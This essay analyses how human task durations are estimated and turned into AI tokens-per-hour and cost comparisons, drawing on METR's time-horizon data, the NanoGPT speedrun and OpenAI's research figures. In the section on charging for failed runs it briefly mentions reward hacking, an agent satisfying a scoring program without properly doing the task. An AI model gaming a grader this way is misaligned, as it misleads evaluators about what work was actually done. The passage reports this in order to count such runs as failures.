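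An estimator can work out the hours in a task of several weeks by finding a similar project with known hours, or by splitting the job into parts and adding up the estimates for each. Suppose a 160-hour task has 20 parts of 8 hours, and each part's estimate is off by as much as METR's baseliners differ from one another. If those errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by only about 20%. But if the estimator underestimates every part by a third, the total will be a third too low, however many parts there are.

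Adding up the parts of a project can also leave out the work of fitting them together. Cotra suggests that it might take two months to split a six-month project into parts that people with no overall view of it could carry out. If those two months come on top of the original six, an estimate based only on the parts misses a quarter of the total time. An eight-hour task has little of this overhead because one person can keep all of it in mind.

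She also reports a METR colleague's proposal to measure the difficulty of very large tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. This makes sense for difficulty, since a big project often consists of many smaller ones that people can do in parallel. Using it for costs would be a serious mistake, because a cost comparison should count the total hours of everyone involved. If ten people finish a project in four 40-hour weeks, 160 working hours pass but the employer pays for 1,600. One person working alone might need only 1,200, because nobody would spend time in meetings.

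Cotra roughly estimates that some large projects AI agents have already built, including a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, would take people many weeks or months. That could mean six weeks or six months, which differ by a factor of about four. The estimate supports her point that agents can do very long tasks when the specification is precise, but it is too vague for calculating tokens per hour of human work.

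Some of METR's new tasks have no natural point at which to stop counting human hours. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A person could spend a day or a month on such a design, and each extra week might improve it. The lack of a stopping point hardly matters to a cost comparison for now, because the models' designs were not useful enough to replace any human hours.

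### What people get wrong about their own time

People who did the work know things an outsider can't see, such as which ideas they tried and dropped, but they still misjudge time. Before a job, people tend to expect it to go faster than similar past jobs did, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Afterwards, they rely on memory unless they kept a log. A contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun who forgets a week of failed experiments from its first months will underestimate how long the work took.

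In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools slowed them down, but the developers believed they had worked faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so its result is out of date for current AI tools. It is still relevant to self-reported hours because it shows that even skilled people can misjudge how fast they worked.

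The developers misjudged the difference between two durations, which is easier to get wrong than either duration alone. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 110 with it. A developer who remembers both times as 25% shorter recalls 75 and 82.5 minutes, and still knows which was faster. Another developer remembers the unassisted time as 10% shorter and the assisted time as 25% shorter, perhaps because waiting for a tool feels less like work, and so recalls 90 and 82.5 minutes and concludes that AI helped. Modest errors in memory can therefore reverse a comparison. A time rating needs only one duration, so the trial is a reason for caution about self-reports, but we can't use it to work out how far to correct them.

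METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer models. These models do appear to speed developers up, but METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to make their work faster, or held back the tasks they expected it to speed up most.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour and doesn't help with the others, so it reduces the total from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 28 hours without AI and 22 with it, and the measured saving is only 21%.

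When developers in such a trial refuse to do certain tasks without AI, this also leaves fewer human times to measure. Tasks done without AI in these trials are one of the few sources of human times on real work rather than on test problems. These times disappear first for the work that AI does best, which is where an employer would want to compare costs.

METR adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. A developer who supervises three agents for two hours finishes three tasks. Each task took two hours from start to finish but used only 40 minutes of the developer's time, and the developer could reasonably report either figure. As one alternative, METR has explored automatically analyzing the records of coding agents' work. Developers then don't have to time themselves, but working out how much time an agent saved still requires a person or model to estimate how long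 the task would have taken without it.

### Engineers' estimates for software repairs

SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to large open-source programs such as matplotlib, which draws charts, and django, which runs websites. Annotators estimated how long each repair would take by imagining an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code doing the work.

Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to check their trend in time horizons. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. They suggest that the estimates may understate how long contractors would take, perhaps by more on easy repairs.

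Adding the same number of minutes to every repair, such as the 80 extra minutes METR's contractors needed on average, shows how that could change the trend. The table below does this for an easy repair that annotators estimated at 10 minutes and a hard one they estimated at 4 hours, assuming that AI models progress from the first to the second in 320 days.

| Human time used | Easy repair | Hard repair | Doublings between them | Doubling time |
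|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated time | 10 minutes | 240 minutes | 4.6 | 70 days |
| Annotated time plus 49 minutes | 59 minutes | 289 minutes | 2.3 | 140 days |
| Annotated time plus 80 minutes | 90 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.8 | 175 days |

An extra 49 minutes per repair would explain almost the whole difference between the two trends. The suggestion is plausible, since METR's contractors needed more than that on its own repository. Other explanations are also possible, because the two sets contain different kinds of work and models may have learned from the public code and discussions that the SWE-bench repairs come from.

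Unlike many other estimates, the annotations specify whose time they describe, so an analyst who wants a freelancer's hours can add the few hours of learning that they leave out. This addition matters most for easy repairs. In the second row of the table, the contractor takes nearly six times the annotated time for the easy repair but only 20% longer for the hard one.

### Sixteen hours for a 1% gain

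METR estimates that each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun takes 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labor. It based this estimate on two contributors' recollections and an estimate by Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup, through 82 recorded improvements.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which human labor and an AI agent make the same progress. At a fixed price of $2,500 per 1%, human progress rises in proportion to spending. The agent's budget goes to tokens and computing. It may find a few cheap improvements early and then find no more, in which case it leads at small budgets but its progress slows until human labor catches up.

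METR started its agents from a March 2026 version that was already very fast and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. A 1.5% gain would cost about $3,750 in human labor, and the full $10,000 of labor would buy a 4% gain.

The 16 hours are hard to reconcile with another figure in The Decoder's account, an estimated $250,000 for the total human effort behind the speedrun, which is about 1,670 hours at $150 each. Making training 33 times faster takes about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, those gains would have taken 5,600 hours and cost about $840,000, more than three times the reported total. The reported total allows fewer than 5 hours per gain.

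Both numbers can be right if early improvements took much less time per 1% gained than later ones. The 82 records average about 20 hours of work and a 4.4% gain. If an early record gained 20% in 10 hours, it took half an hour per 1%, while a recent one that gained 0.5% in the same time took 20 hours per 1%. An average that gives each record equal weight depends heavily on the slower recent ones. Alternatively, 1% may mean 1% of the original 45 minutes. Volunteers have removed 97% of that time, which at 16 hours per 1% would cost about $233,000, close to the reported total.

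Rising costs seem the more likely explanation, because METR compares the $2,500 with gains of about 1% that agents made on an already fast version. In that case, 16 hours is a reasonable estimate for recent progress but far too high for the early records, and the next 1% may take even longer. Using the overall average of about 5 hours instead would put the human cost at roughly $700 per 1%, and human labor would then overtake the AI agents at a much smaller budget.

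### Whether the interviews and the model confirm each other

When two methods arrive at the same number, their agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right if both could have made the same mistake.

If the interview and model estimates had independent errors as large as the differences among METR's baseliners, they would fall within 20% of each other only about one time in eight. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against large independent errors. It doesn't rule out an error that affects both methods equally, which could have arisen in several ways.

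Most obviously, the two estimates may share a source. The speedrun is a public project, and an outside model has little to judge its effort by except what participants have published. If the most active contributors wrote much of that material, METR's interviews and Opus 4.6's estimate could both reflect their view of the work.

Both figures can also leave out the time of people who never set a record. The interviews covered two of the most productive contributors, who know the code very well, and the model estimated the effort behind successful improvements. If the people left out spent half as many hours as the successful contributors, each 1% gain took 24 hours in total rather than 16. An employer with a team of researchers would have to pay for that time too, because nobody knows in advance whose ideas will work.

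Rounding may also help explain why the two estimates match. Sixteen hours is two eight-hour working days, and "about two days" is a natural answer from someone unsure whether a job took 12 hours or 20. Two rough guesses are more likely to coincide when both are rounded to a convenient number.

Failed ideas are the best test of how much information the model had. They took up most of the contributors' time. If they accounted for 12 of the 16 hours, an estimate based only on the finished code should have been about 4 hours. Opus 4.6 estimated 16, so it must have either allowed for the failures or overestimated the successful work by enough to make up for them. METR could distinguish these explanations by prompting the model for separate estimates of the time spent on failed and successful ideas, then comparing them with the contributors' own figures.

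For now, the agreement is weaker evidence than a second, independent measurement would be. If a few contributors logged their hours during their next attempts, the record would be more convincing than further interviews or estimates from more models, and keeping it would take them only a minute or two a day.

### The human hours in OpenAI's research figures

AI companies also use estimated hours in publications about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of internal research tasks that AI agents complete on their own, grouped by the hours of human work the tasks were "estimated to require".

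| Estimated human work | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI calls both the hours and the success rates estimates. Fitting METR's time-horizon formula to the two rows, with each group placed at its geometric middle, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the March figure lies well outside the range of the data. The result also depends heavily on the hour estimates. If they were all half the true time, the October horizon would double to 4.4 hours.

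Random errors instead make AI performance appear to fall more gently with task length than it really does. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of tasks that really take 3 hours and 30% of those that take 6. If estimators put a quarter of each kind in the wrong group, the measured success rates become 52.5% and 37.5%, which halves the difference from 30 percentage points to 15. The flatter curve lengthens some time horizons and shortens others. The fitted curve for October reaches 80% success at 16 minutes, about an eighth of its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon were five times its 80% horizon, as is typical of METR's tasks, it would reach 80% at 27 minutes.

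In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such company figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He estimates that agents complete 80% of tasks that are around 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's results for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam accepts that METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers and that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, but he says the gaps are too large for this to explain.

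His tenfold allowance leaves gaps of about 4.1 and 3.3. The OpenAI gap is sensitive to that allowance, since dividing 33 by the slowdown of 5 to 18 times among METR's contractors leaves between 1.8 and 6.6. Any such allowance also assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project. If they are for a new hire, familiarity explains little of the gap.

Naam is probably right that real research is harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, even after accounting for length. But the ratio of 33 also reflects differences in how the human hours were set, so it doesn't measure the gap between benchmarks and real work.

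The type of work affects the estimates too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. The time spent on monitoring is particularly hard to estimate. A researcher who checks an eight-hour run every half hour, for three minutes each time, works for 48 minutes, so one estimator might put the task at eight hours and another at less than one. If OpenAI's group of longest tasks includes many like this, it includes work that takes people little effort and that agents usually complete.

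Another OpenAI number probably measures how long agents ran rather than human hours. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" of eight hours for every day that a researcher worked, or about 25 agent-hours a day. If these hours are running time, they can't be used as H. Agents usually work faster than people, so 25 agent-hours could replace more than 25 human hours, but agents also spend time on work that fails. At four times human speed, 25 agent-hours would replace 100 human hours if everything succeeded, but only about 33 if a third of the time produced usable work.

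### Testing an estimator against timed tasks

An evaluator can test an estimator on tasks with known durations. METR could give an engineer or an AI model only the written instructions for tasks it has timed, then compare the estimates with the measured times. The average error on a logarithmic scale would show whether the estimator is generally too high or too low, and the spread of the errors would show how far to trust a single estimate.

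The comparison should also show whether the errors change with task length. Suppose a model estimates 45 minutes for a 30-minute task and 5 hours for an 8-hour task. Its estimates are too close together, and a straight line fitted to these points on a logarithmic scale would correct them. Extending that line to longer tasks is much riskier. It would turn an estimate of 20 hours into about 61 hours, and data from tasks of up to eight hours can't show whether that is right or whether the model's errors level off.

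Only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January set have measured times that estimates can be checked against. If an estimator's errors varied as much as baseliners' times do, five tasks would give the average error to within a factor of about 1.6, 80% of the time. People have finished all five, so an estimator who does well on them might do worse on tasks that nobody has completed.

METR has published the durations of some of its tasks, and an AI model that saw them in training may recall them instead of estimating. AI estimators should therefore be tested on times that have never been public. A model may also give a task a long estimate because the task is hard for AI. Its estimates would then match AI success rates more closely than human working time, and a time horizon calculated from them would look more reliable than it is. Comparing the estimates with measured times for tasks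 that are slow for people but easy for AI, such as reading a long log file, would expose this problem.

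## Turning human hours into tokens per hour

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the whole record of the work so far, so the model processes the same text again and again. The tokens-per-hour factor, F, can vary a hundredfold depending on whether an analyst counts the repeated tokens.

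### Which tokens to count

AI companies charge different prices for different kinds of token. Output tokens are what the model writes, including its reasoning, and cost the most. Fresh input tokens are text the model reads for the first time. Cached input tokens are text it has already read, which the company stores in processed form and charges for at a steep discount. Anthropic also charges for putting text into the cache.

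Suppose an agent completes a task that takes a person one hour, at these invented prices:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50,000 | $16.00 | $0.80 |
| Fresh input | 200,000 | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | 4,750,000 | $0.20 | $0.95 |
| All tokens | 5,000,000 | $0.43 on average | $2.15 |

F is 5 million tokens per human hour counting all tokens, 250,000 excluding cached tokens, and 50,000 counting only output. Each figure is correct, but each needs a price that matches the tokens it counts. Multiplying 5 million tokens by the output price gives $80, which is 37 times the actual cost.

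Real agents may reread even more. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an Opus model. The model read 15.31 billion tokens, 99.3% of them from the cache, and wrote 20.2 million, about one for every 760 it read. Caching cut the bill by 88.6%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a test of repairs that need changes in several places, cached text made up 96% of Claude Code's input.

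Cached text can be the largest item on the bill, even at a discount. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of a repair, although the paper puts the price of an output token at roughly 80 times that of a cached one.

An analyst can't assume the discount will apply. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran several agents on DeepSeek V4 Flash through one provider. The cache supplied 92% to 98% of the input for two of the agents, pi and Codex, but only 2% to 11% for Claude Code. With the next version of the model, Claude Code got more than half its prompt from the cache on nearly every request. If the cache supplied only 10% of the input in the invented example, the bill would rise from $2.15 to nearly $10, but F would still be 5 million.

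Using fewer tokens can also cost more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information. It is therefore safest to record each kind of token separately, apply a dated price list, and report dollars per human hour alongside F.

### Charging for failed runs

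If every run uses T tokens and succeeds with probability p, an employer who repeats the task until it succeeds needs 1/p runs on average:

tokens per success = T / p

With 2 million tokens per run and a 50% success rate, each success takes 4 million tokens. If failed runs use a different number of tokens from successful ones, the formula becomes:

tokens per success = T(success) + T(failure) × (1 − p) / p

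The last fraction is the average number of failures for each success. If failed runs in the example use 3 million tokens, each success takes 5 million.

Failed attempts seem to use more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, then compared the 100 repairs that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failed repairs, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. The failed repairs were probably harder, which would explain part of the increase. Bai and colleagues suggest that models also can't reliably detect tasks they can't solve, so they keep retrying and rereading.

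The T/p formula assumes that a second run has the same chance of success as the first, which isn't true of every task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, so its overall success rate is 50%. Running every task once then takes 2T per success. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always fails could give those to a person and rerun the others until they succeeded, which would use an average of 1.5T per task. Rerunning the tasks it always fails would use tokens indefinitely.

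METR publishes its raw run data and now launches six runs per task. If six runs use 3 million tokens each and four succeed, the average is 4.5 million tokens per success, including the tokens used by the failed runs. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly. Such a run should count as a failure, but its tokens still belong in the total.

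If T includes failed runs, H should include people's failed attempts too, because otherwise the comparison counts only the AI's failures.

### Adding the time people spend checking

Someone often has to check an agent's work before using it. If a reviewer checks every run, the cost of each accepted result is:

cost per accepted result = (token cost per run + reviewer's wage × hours per review) / p

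Suppose a run costs $2.15, half of all runs succeed, and a reviewer on $60 an hour takes 10 minutes to check each run. An accepted result then costs $4.30 in tokens and $20 in reviewing. If an automatic test rejects all the failures first, the reviewer checks only one run per accepted result, and the total falls from $24.30 to $14.30. A person on the same wage would cost $60 for the hour's work and $10 for the review.

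In this example, even a free model would save the employer less than a fifth of the $24.30. Checking time is best left out of F and added separately, because its cost depends on wages rather than token prices.

### Pooling over several tasks

An F based on one task can be badly unrepresentative. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' time estimates for each SWE-bench repair and found only a modest rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means that the two orders match perfectly. About 7% of the repairs rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated over an hour.

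Cost also varies between repeats of the same run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the most expensive of three identical runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. An analyst should therefore average several runs of each task before combining tasks.

In an invented example, three tasks take a person 1, 4 and 16 hours, and an AI uses 2, 6 and 60 million tokens on them. The ratios are 2, 1.5 and 3.75 million tokens per human hour.

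| Method | Million tokens per human hour | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens divided by total hours | 3.2 | How many tokens will this mix of tasks need? |
| Ordinary average of the ratios | 2.4 | How many would a workload need if each kind of task filled the same number of hours? |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 2.2 | What is the ratio for a typical task? |

The ratio of totals is usually the right one to use for a budget, provided that the tasks resemble the planned work. The geometric mean would predict about 47 million tokens for these 21 hours of work, but the AI used 68 million.

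The geometric mean is better for comparing two models, because no single task dominates it. If a new model halves the tokens on any one of the three tasks, the geometric mean falls by 21%. The ratio of totals falls by 44% if that task is the longest, but by 1.5% if it is the shortest.

A set of tasks may also contain many near-copies, which would count too heavily in either kind of average. Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates by weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine tasks from one family then count as much as three unrelated tasks. An analyst can use the same weights for F.

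All three methods assume that the AI completes every task. If it always failed the 16-hour task, it would have used 68 million tokens to replace 5 hours of work, or 13.6 million per hour. Dropping the failed task from the data would give 1.6 million per hour. The lower figure is right for an employer who knows beforehand which tasks to give the AI, and the higher figure is right for one who has to find out by trying. *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a website that analyzes METR's data, ranks models by the tokens they need for "one successful autonomous hour".

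### What AI work has cost per human hour

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), looked for a trend in the "hourly cost" of AI agents. He defines this as the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon, divided by the human hours the task takes.

Ord first asked METR for its total spending on each model. METR explained that these totals wouldn't work, because METR lets agents continue until their performance stops improving and doesn't try to stop them promptly. For some models the total was just enough to reach their best performance, and for others it was many times more than needed. METR's run data has the same problem, so an F calculated from total tokens may be too high.

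Ord instead used a chart from METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. For each model, he found the point with the lowest cost per human hour, which he calls the sweet spot. The last column below doubles his figures to include the cost of failures, since a model fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon.

| Model and point on the chart | AI cost per human hour | Cost including failed runs |
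|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | $80 |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $700 |

The human engineers in the chart cost $120 an hour. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and o3, cost so much more than the others. METR had apparently estimated their prices from those of the older o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. Epoch AI's figure of $1 to $10 for GPT-5 on a one-hour task, at a 2025 price of $10 per million output tokens, also suggests the chart's cost for GPT-5 is too high.

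In METR's July 2026 NanoGPT test, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it and human labor make equal progress, was $3,300. At 16 hours for each 1% gain, $3,300 buys about 21 hours of human work, so the agent cost about $156 per human hour. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which leaves roughly $16 to $47 per human hour for tokens.

METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, so the full $156 is probably higher than necessary. But the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup. Counting only that part raises the token cost to between $26 and $78 per human hour.

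The 16-hour figure also depends more on the contributors' memories than it appears to. METR used Opus 4.6 to estimate the human effort, and the original estimate was about 10 hours per 1% gain. METR then multiplied the model's hours by 1.58 to match what contributors had reported for six records, which is partly why the interviews and the model agree so closely.

TasteVal, the 2026 test of experimental design, gives a much lower cost. Its best model cost $282 per attempt, or about $4 for each of the 67 hours that the median expert worked. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because TasteVal's models designed experiments for new problems, while the NanoGPT agents had to improve a program that people had been optimizing for almost two years.

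### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. He concluded that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing, and that practical uses of AI will fall further behind it. He called the evidence moderate and the correlation weak, since the chart covers only a few models. A later METR chart with token counts and more models showed a similar correlation but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

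A higher AI bill per task may only mean the tasks are longer. Up to a certain task length, an AI probably needs about twice as many tokens for twice as much work, just as a person needs twice as many hours. Its cost then stays a constant share of the human cost. Beyond that length, extra spending achieves less and less, and the share rises.

A better model can extend the range of task lengths over which AI costs a constant share of the human cost. If an old model does one-hour tasks at 5% of the human cost and a new one does four-hour tasks at the same 5%, AI labor is as competitive as before. Ord's worry would be justified if the new model could do four-hour tasks only at, say, 50%.

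Ord's own figures show where the constant share ends for GPT-5. A 45-minute task cost about $10 and a 2-hour task $240, so the cost rose about 25-fold while the task length grew less than threefold. At that rate, doubling the length of a task multiplies its cost by nearly ten. An error in OpenAI's prices wouldn't change the ratio between the two costs, because it would change both by the same factor.

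The constant-share argument is therefore reasonable for tasks well within a model's ability, and Ord's warning applies to tasks near its limit. To understand the trend, an employer needs to know what the same 2-hour task would cost with a later model, and neither GPT-5 figure shows that. METR could find out by tracking the cost of a fixed set of tasks, at a fixed success rate, as new models appear.

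The share probably stays constant over a shorter range in real research than on METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions. A researcher often has to work out what the problem is. An agent that lacks the researcher's judgment may use many tokens on wrong approaches, and a longer project gives it more chances to do so.

### Counting digital workers without timing anyone

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers" depends partly on an F of 30,000 tokens an hour, which is an assumed human thinking speed and isn't based on any task. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens match the work of about 80 million people.

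Epoch AI contrasts its method, which is based on thinking speed, with an older one that compares computing power with the human brain's. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day could run only about 100,000 workers. This estimate is about 800 times smaller than Epoch AI's, although neither method uses measurements of people doing a job.

Epoch AI's division also requires the same kind of token in both numbers. The 19 trillion tokens are GPT-5's output, so the tokens per human hour must be output tokens too. If an analyst also counted the tokens the model read, the number of workers would be far too low. In the Claude Code figures, the model read 760 tokens for each one it wrote, which would make the result too low by a factor of more than 700.

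### Matching the wage to the people who were timed

A cost comparison should use the wage of the people who were timed, because faster people usually earn more. Epoch AI does this fairly well when it compares GPT-5 with an engineer earning $50 to $100 an hour, since METR reportedly paid its contractors the same base rate, plus bonuses.

In the NanoGPT test, the hourly rate is a weaker match for the people whose hours were counted. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000 a year, which METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. But the self-reported hours came from two people who had made 25 of the contest's 82 records, and a junior researcher would probably take longer.

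A 1% gain would cost $4,800 instead of $2,400 if a junior researcher took twice as long, or if the two contributors could earn $300 an hour elsewhere. In either case, pairing the experienced contributors' hours with a junior wage understates the cost of human labor.

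## How errors in human hours carry into tokens per hour

Because the human hours H are the denominator of the tokens-per-hour factor F, an error in them passes into F at full size and in the opposite direction. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

log F = log T − log H

If the hours are too low by a factor of k, log H is too low by log k and log F is too high by the same amount. This makes both F and the cost of replacing an hour of human work k times too high. Analysts divide a flow of tokens by F to get the number of researcher-equivalents, so that number is k times too low.

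Factors describe these errors better than percentages do. Hours that are 50% too low double F, but hours that are 50% too high reduce it by only a third. An error of a factor of two changes F by a factor of two in either direction, doubling it if the hours are too low and halving it if they are too high.

Token counts contain errors too. If the two errors are independent, the square of their combined size on a logarithmic scale is the sum of their squares. Suppose the token count is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the human hours by a factor of 2.3. F is then typically off by a factor of 2.5. Perfect token counts would reduce this only to 2.3, while perfect hours would reduce it to 1.5, so an analyst who can improve only one would gain more from improving the hours.

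### One repair with two values of F

Suppose an AI uses one million tokens to fix METR's crashing plotting script, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81. F is then 0.74 million tokens per contractor-hour and 12 million per maintainer-hour. At eight hours a day, a company that produces 1 billion tokens a day could match about 169 contractors but only about 10 maintainers.

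Each value is correct for the worker it describes. But if an analyst uses the contractor's hours to draw a conclusion about maintainers, F is too low by a factor of 16.2.

The gap is smaller in dollars if the maintainer earns more than the contractor. At $10 per million tokens, the AI's repair costs $10. If the contractor earns $100 an hour, the 81 minutes cost $135, or 13.5 times as much as the AI's repair. The table shows how the comparison changes with the maintainer's wage.

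| Maintainer's hourly wage | Cost of the maintainer's 5 minutes | Maintainer's cost divided by AI cost | Remaining gap between contractor and maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $8.33 | 0.83 | 16.2 times |
| $150 | $12.50 | 1.25 | 10.8 times |
| $300 | $25.00 | 2.5 | 5.4 times |
| $1,620 | $135.00 | 13.5 | None |

The gap closes completely only at an unrealistic wage. A faster worker's higher wage offsets their shorter hours only to the extent that employers pay for that speed. Employers pay for general skill, but much less for knowledge of one repository, because that knowledge is worth little to other employers. Matching the wage to the worker therefore removes much of the error that comes from skill but little of the error that comes from familiarity. Researcher-equivalents don't involve wages, so neither error is reduced in that measure.

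### Errors that average out and errors that remain

Random differences between baseliners cause independent errors, which partly cancel over many tasks. A shared error, such as one from an unusually fast pool of people, shifts all the time ratings in the same direction.

The difference matters because people vary so much in how long they take. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data uses a between-person standard deviation of 0.83 in the natural logarithm of hours, a factor of about 2.3. METR's own figure is 0.78, a factor of 2.2. With n independent attempts, the error in the average logarithm shrinks to 0.83/√n. For two baselines on each of 50 tasks, or 100 attempts, the error is 0.083, or about 8%.

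A shared error of the same size doesn't shrink. The table gives each typical error as a factor, assuming two baselines per task.

| Number of tasks | Independent error | Independent and shared error combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.04 | 2.3 |

If a shared error this large exists, timing more people from the same pool hardly improves F after about ten tasks. Nobody has shown that such an error exists. The 2.3 is a stress-test value based on the differences between individuals, and a pool's average speed is probably closer to that of typical researchers than one person's speed is to another's.

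The 8% is also a low estimate, because it was calculated as if 100 different people made the attempts. METR's contractors made about four attempts each. If 25 people supply the 100 attempts, and half of the variance between attempts comes from lasting differences in speed, the error rises to about 13%. Dividing total tokens by total hours raises it further, because a few long tasks then supply most of the hours. If five tasks take 16 hours each and 45 take one hour each, errors average out about as well as they would over 12 tasks of equal length, and the error is close to 19% even with 100 different people.

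The Decoder reports that METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun compared all six AI models with the same estimate of human effort. If METR's estimate of 16 hours per 1% gain is wrong, the cost per human hour is wrong by the same factor for every model. This wouldn't change the ranking of the models, but testing a seventh model wouldn't correct the error.

Timing a second group of people on some of the same tasks would reveal a shared error. Suppose METR already has two contractor times for each of ten tasks and then times two engineers from an AI laboratory on each. With a spread of 2.3, the ratio of the two groups' speeds would typically be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. If the tasks take four hours on average, the 20 new attempts need about 80 hours. Having the contractors spend those 80 hours on ten new tasks instead would give no information about how fast the engineers work.

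The choice of people affects results outside software too. *Project Euler* is a public collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates AI models' time horizons on these problems and warns that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline. By contrast, replacing METR's logistic curve with exponential decay in human time left the models' ranking much the same and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude.

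### How averaging makes F too high

Independent errors in human hours can also bias the average tokens per hour, however many tasks are included, because the hours are in the denominator. Suppose an AI uses 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person either 1 hour or 4 hours, with equal probability. The AI then uses either 1 million or 250,000 tokens per human hour, which average 625,000. But over many such tasks, it uses 1 million tokens for every 2.5 human hours, or 400,000 per hour. The average of the ratios is 56% higher than this second figure, which is the one an employer needs for a budget.

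The bias arises because hours are the denominator of F, so underestimating them raises F by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. If hours follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of 2.3, the average of F over all possible hours is 41% above its value at the median hours and about twice its value at the average hours.

The same thing happens when an analyst calculates F for each task and takes the ordinary average. With one baseline per task, random differences between people make that average 41% higher than the typical ratio. The excess falls to 19% with two baselines per task and 12% with three. Adding tasks makes the average more stable but does not reduce the excess. Averaging the logarithms of F avoids the problem, as does dividing total tokens by total hours when the analyst wants a budget.

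A computer simulation can reintroduce the error if an analyst draws thousands of plausible values for H and reports the mean of the resulting F values, which overstates the cost of AI labor. The mean number of researcher-equivalents from the same simulation is also 41% above its median, because that number rises in proportion to H. Reporting both means would therefore make AI labor seem more expensive and more plentiful than the medians imply. Multiplying the two means gives about twice as many tokens as the company produces, while multiplying the two medians gives the correct total.

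### The November 2026 reanalysis

The best available test of errors in METR's human times is a reanalysis that ErnestScribbler posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. It treats those times as uncertain because there were few attempts, some attempts failed, and nobody completed some of the tasks. The post was not peer reviewed, and its author says that AI wrote practically all of the code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

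Several analysts have left out the uncertainty in human times. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth models to METR's data. The models fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts, and Moss acknowledged that his intervals were too narrow because he had treated the human times as known.

All of ErnestScribbler's findings concern time horizons, and they carry over to F in different ways.

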